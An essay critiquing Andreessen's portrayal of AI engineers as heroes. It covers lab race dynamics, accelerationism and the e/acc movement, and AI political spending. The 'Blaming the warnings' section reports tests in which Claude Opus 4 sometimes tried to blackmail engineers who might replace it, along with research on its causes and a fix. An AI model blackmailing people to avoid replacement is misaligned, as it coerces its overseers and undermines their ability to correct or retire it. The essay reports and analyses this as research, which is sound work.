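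Anthropic put off the main stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, for reasons Amodei gave in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company had decided that the models required better security and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

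A careful company would do this, and Anthropic gave something up to do it. In doing so, Anthropic also admitted that the existing safeguards were not good enough for the next model, and six weeks is a short time to fix a problem that researchers have not fully solved.

Amodei (2026) gives a more general answer to the charge of recklessness in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI and is not fixed in advance, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. If he is right, Ben's 5% depends partly on what Ben does, and Ben might do more good by staying and working carefully than by leaving.

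That is a better defense than Andreessen's, because it admits the danger and judges the engineers by what they do about it. Its weak point is that it assumes careful work will be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

### How careful people can run a reckless race

Even if every engineer is careful, the industry as a whole may not be. Suppose five labs are racing and the total risk of catastrophe is 5%. If all five slowed down, the risk would fall to 1%. If only one did, the risk would fall to 4.8%, and that lab would lose customers, staff and influence over how the others build AI. The people at each lab can reasonably conclude that slowing down alone is not worth it. If all five labs decide this way, the risk stays at 5%, although every lab would have preferred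 1%.

The numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky described this reasoning in 2023, and Amodei's remark about how close the companies are suggests that the pressure is real. That pressure makes individual blame difficult, because each lab's contribution to the danger looks small and perhaps justified even though the total does not.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, reply that slowing down is dangerous too. They argue that people are dying now of diseases AI might cure, and that China could take the lead while American labs wait. Andreessen made the point about disease in a later manifesto.

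The argument about lives is serious, and we can roughly estimate its strength. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, then counting only people alive today, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. For Ben, that means lowering the risk from 5% to below 4.25%. The real threshold is much lower, because the assumption that AI would end all death at once is absurdly generous to the accelerationists. But a delay would still have to make people safer to justify the lives lost.

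That is why China matters so much to the argument. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year-long pause by the United States alone could erase it. If the Chinese labs that caught up were less careful, the pause might increase the risk. Amodei, whose position here is close to Andreessen's, considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

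Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks no American lead is long enough for that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that the offer is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. China might not agree, but accelerationists cannot assume that it would refuse.

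The race between labs can excuse an engineer who would gladly slow down if the others did. That engineer has good reason to welcome rules that bind all the labs. But Andreessen wants the labs to go as fast as they can, and in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Girishankar, he still listed regulation among the biggest barriers to progress. An engineer who joins him in opposing any common limit cannot also claim that competition left them no choice.

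## What the hero story does in the case for faster AI

Andreessen could have argued for building AI quickly without calling anyone a hero. New medicines, higher wages and a lead over China would be worth just as much if the engineers were ordinary people doing a job. The closing passage about heroes adds no evidence for speed, but it is likely to change how readers see anyone who objects.

### From the machines to their makers

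Andreessen starts by presenting today's engineers as successors to the pioneers of neural networks, who worked for decades among doubters and turned out to be right. A reader who has just admired the pioneers may expect critics of today's labs to be wrong too, even though the pioneers' success gives those critics more reason to worry. The earlier doubters thought neural networks would never amount to much, while today's critics worry because the networks work so well.

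Andreessen then moves from the machines to the people who make them. The critics of 2023 mostly asked whether anyone could control the systems that the labs were building, and calling the builders "heroes, every one" doesn't answer that question. If an inspector reports that a new bridge may collapse under heavy traffic, and the builder replies that his crew are fine young people and he is proud of them, he may be right about the crew, but drivers still don't know whether the bridge is safe to cross.

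The hero story also makes people who propose safety tests for large AI models look as if they have insulted the engineers, even though they have said nothing about anyone's morals. Andreessen makes no exception for them when he complains of a "wall of fear-mongering," so they have to deny thinking ill of engineers before anyone discusses the tests.

Choosing engineers as the heroes also helps Andreessen's case. The pause letter addressed labs, and the licenses Altman suggested would have bound companies. Andreessen responds by defending young engineers, whose great-grandparents he also mentions. They are much easier to like than a company worth billions or a fund that owns part of it. His own fund appears only in the last sentence, as a loyal supporter of the engineers, so readers could easily forget that it also has a financial stake in the outcome.

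### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) told a similar story about technology in general. He writes that people "properly glorified" technology for hundreds of years, until recently. He admires "the great technologists and industrialists who came before us" and hopes to make them proud. In his account, the builders now go on a "Hero's Journey," conquering dragons and bringing home the spoils for their community.

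In June he denied that AI engineers were reckless, and in October he listed among his values a belief "in risk, in leaps into the unknown." These positions are compatible, because many risks are justified, but he gave no way to tell brave risks from reckless ones. He even included "risk management" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, along with "existential risk," "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until they know more about it.

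"Our enemies are not bad people," Andreessen writes, "but rather bad ideas." He doesn't keep to this generous distinction. His enemies soon include the credentialed expert who is "playing God with everyone else's lives," and he says people who hold the bad ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage.

In place of footnotes, he ends with 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Most are economists, philosophers and writers, and few have much to do with AI. McCulloch, Pitts, Turing, Wiener and Rosenblatt are all missing. One saint, John Galt, is a fictional inventor from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The list was not put together with much care. It includes Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his old age warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race, even though Andreessen names "existential risk" as an enemy slogan.

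In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, the political scientist Farrell (2023) treats Andreessen's manifesto as a religious creed and counts at least 113 uses of "we believe." He also points out that the economist Friedrich Hayek, one of the manifesto's saints, fiercely criticized what he called the "religion of the engineers."

The harshest passage is about AI. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives," and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder." In June he had complained that critics were accusing engineers of being reckless with people's lives. Accusing those critics of murder is a more serious charge, and it is hard to reconcile with his assurance that his enemies are not bad people.

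Scientists use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a pause in training larger ones could delay a cure. Fortune (2023) overlooked this when it asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. But Fortune also asked about the lives AI might end, and Andreessen has no answer to that. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, points out in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* that Andreessen calls deaths from delay murder but does not say the same of deaths from a lack of oversight. If people who delay a useful system are responsible for the patients it would have saved, people who release a dangerous one are at least as responsible for its victims. Applying this rule to both groups leaves the argument about AI's risks unsettled.

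### Effective accelerationism

Two of the first names on the list of saints are pseudonymous accounts on X, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The people behind them founded the online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. *Forbes* later identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

Andreessen shares the e/acc movement's main conclusion. He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development." He and the e/acc founders both use the phrase "techno-capital machine" for markets and inventions that feed each other's growth. They also have the same opponents, whom e/acc supporters call "decels."

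Andreessen and Verdon's camp differ over why growth is good and whom it is for. Verdon and his allies start from thermodynamics. They describe life and civilization as processes that capture energy and use it ever faster, and want people to help the process along. This is a weak basis for ethics, since a tendency in nature may be good, bad or neither. Andreessen took an interest in the physics, and his 2025 conversation with Ellis covered the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc. But in the manifesto he mostly argues that growth benefits people, through cures, wages and cheap energy, for example.

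The founders also wrote in 2022 that e/acc had no particular allegiance to biological life, so they could count it a success if machines replaced humans, and an e/acc hero might serve whatever comes after humanity. Andreessen's heroes serve humanity itself, since he insists that people will always be "the masters of technology" and that the machines "work for us." Yet he credits the "techno-capital machine" to another of his saints, the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote in the 1990s that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Andreessen answers Land only by asserting that the machine is "not anti-human."

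### Blaming the warnings

In 2026 Andreessen reportedly made a new charge against the critics, that their warnings had taught AI to misbehave. He was speaking to Erik Torenberg on his own firm's podcast, The a16z Show, in the episode *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI*. The exact wording is uncertain because the details come from an unofficial summary of the May 11 episode, and the show's own description mentions only AI narratives "from fear to hype." According to the summary, Andreessen said Anthropic had traced blackmail by its model Claude to "AI-doomer literature" in the training data, so the model was acting out scenarios the doomers had written. He advised against building a killer AI, and then against training it on text saying it is supposed to be one.

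In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail engineers after learning that they might replace it, Euronews (2026) reported. Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil," so Andreessen had some basis for what he said.

The research behind that statement gives his argument less support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations and settled mainly on gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the tests the model was working as an agent that could use tools. They think that where the safety training gave it no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from a vast amount of text. In their view, it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They say it "most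 likely" picked up those expectations from science fiction.

Two results support this account. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing someone else. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the values they wanted it to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A small set of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked even better.

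Andreessen is therefore partly right, because what people write about AI can affect how it behaves. But science fiction is different from the arguments of AI safety researchers, and engineers decide what to train a model on and how to correct it afterward. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the fault in their own company's training and found ways to reduce it.

In 2023 Andreessen called it a superstition that AI could develop motives and turn on people. His new charge undermines that defense. If a model can blackmail its makers because it was trained on too many stories about evil machines, the people who said models might act against their makers had a point.

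### Praise, motives and a single dial

Andreessen's supporters have a better argument than the one about doom writing. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen told James Pethokoukis, a sympathetic policy writer whose own book shares many of the manifesto's themes, that many people were actively trying to demoralize those who build things. He said that doing something new is hard, and harder when people are telling you that "you're bad and evil for trying." Praise may well help. Talented young people choose careers partly by what others admire, and if everyone treats AI work as shameful, conscientious people may be the first to leave it. But this is a reason to praise engineers for careful work in particular, including holding back a product that failed a safety test.

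The manifesto also makes an economic case for admiring inventors. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio." The figure is good evidence against the view that inventors get rich only by taking from others. It is much less useful for judging AI risk, because the public would also suffer most of the harm from a disaster. It also doesn't show that inventors are heroes. Andreessen himself quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence, and adds that markets do not require people to be well intentioned. On that view, society can benefit from AI even if the engineers who build it care only about their salaries.

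Jacobs disputes the word "heroes," but he picks poor examples. He says many of the engineers are selfish and greedy, and names Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of Three Arrows Capital, who ran cryptocurrency businesses. Andreessen had himself listed Bankman-Fried among the wealthy donors to what he called the "AI risk" cult. Jacobs is more convincing when he points out that Andreessen accuses his critics of being paid to attack AI but doesn't examine his own interest, even though he gets richer the more AI succeeds.

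A financial interest does not make an argument false, so Andreessen could be right about wages or China however much he has invested. The same reasoning applies to the salaried safety researchers whose warnings he wanted readers to discount. He can't consistently ask readers to overlook his investments but hold the researchers' salaries against them.

A person's financial interest matters more when they offer a judgment without reasons, because readers have no argument to check and must trust the person. Andreessen offers such a judgment when he writes "I do not believe they are reckless or villains," and he stands to profit if readers agree.

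Other critics object to having to choose a side. Paris Marx, in *The Religion of Techno Optimism*, complains that Andreessen and his e/acc friends let people be either techno-optimists who never question the faith or enemies. Marx thinks people should want to stop the future that group is selling. A writer for 404 Media, who likes technology in general but expected to be called a "decel", says Andreessen is fighting a strawman.

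Zvi Mowshowitz is harder for Andreessen to dismiss because the two agree about so much. In his June 2023 post "The Dial of Progress," Mowshowitz argued that people like Andreessen treat progress as a single dial that society can only turn up or down. On this view, anyone who wants to slow AI is also slowing everything else, including housing, energy and medicine. Mowshowitz wants faster progress in most of those fields but makes an exception for AI because he considers it dangerous. The manifesto's list of enemies fits his description well, since Andreessen puts "existential risk" and "de-growth" in one campaign, as if the same people must believe in both.

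It makes some sense to see caution about AI as part of a wider caution about building new things. Andreessen argues that excessive caution about nuclear power did enormous harm, and a society that gets used to blocking one technology may find it easier to block the next. But that prediction about politics is no reason to think AI is as safe as a new apartment building.

### The pledge in dollars

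Andreessen promised that his firm would back as many of the engineers as it could, and it was already doing so. In March 2023, three months before the essay, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. That spring it also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI. In December it led a round of about $415 million in Mistral, a French company known for AI models that anyone can download. Other investors contributed to these rounds, so the firm's own share was smaller than these totals.

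Andreessen also promised to stand by the engineers' "work 100%," which is rash because that work isn't finished. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. The lawsuit doesn't prove the allegation, but a sensible backer would want to know what had happened before deciding how firmly to stand by the product.

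The support later became political. Fortune (2025) reported in August the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political groups with $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network would help politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its main policy aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network's money.

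Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Their $50 million is about 62% of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed counts. By April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figure is hard to check because one affiliate does not have to disclose its donors.

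Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against its biggest target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June. A rival network, Public First, which favors regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic, also spent money on the race. Together, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

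People who build AI were therefore paying for both sides of the campaign. Andreessen had promised to stand alongside all of them, but his money went to the side that wanted fewer rules. His 2023 wording made an Anthropic engineer who supported Bores's bill as much a hero as anyone else building AI, but he was paying to defeat Bores.

The general election went badly for the network. It spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI groups were defeated. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Andreessen can still make his case to the president,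 whom he now advises as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

### Do hero stories persuade?

Election results are weak evidence of whether people accept the hero story, because voters had many other things to consider. Experiments can isolate a story's effect. In 2014, the political scientist Michael Jones published one on climate change. He randomly assigned American adults in an online survey to read either a plain list of facts or one of three stories, each with heroes and villains he had designed to appeal to people with a particular cultural outlook. Readers who felt warmly toward a story's hero were more likely to accept the story's claims about the danger and what to do about it.

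Jones assigned the stories at random but could not control how much readers liked the hero, and some may have liked him because they already agreed with him. Jones's heroes were also trying to get people to take a risk seriously, while Andreessen wants readers to worry less about one.

Still, if the story depends on readers liking the hero, Andreessen chose well by focusing on young engineers and mentioning the investor only in the last sentence. The story should work best on readers who already admire Silicon Valley. People who distrust the industry may not like its engineers any more after hearing a venture capitalist call them heroes.
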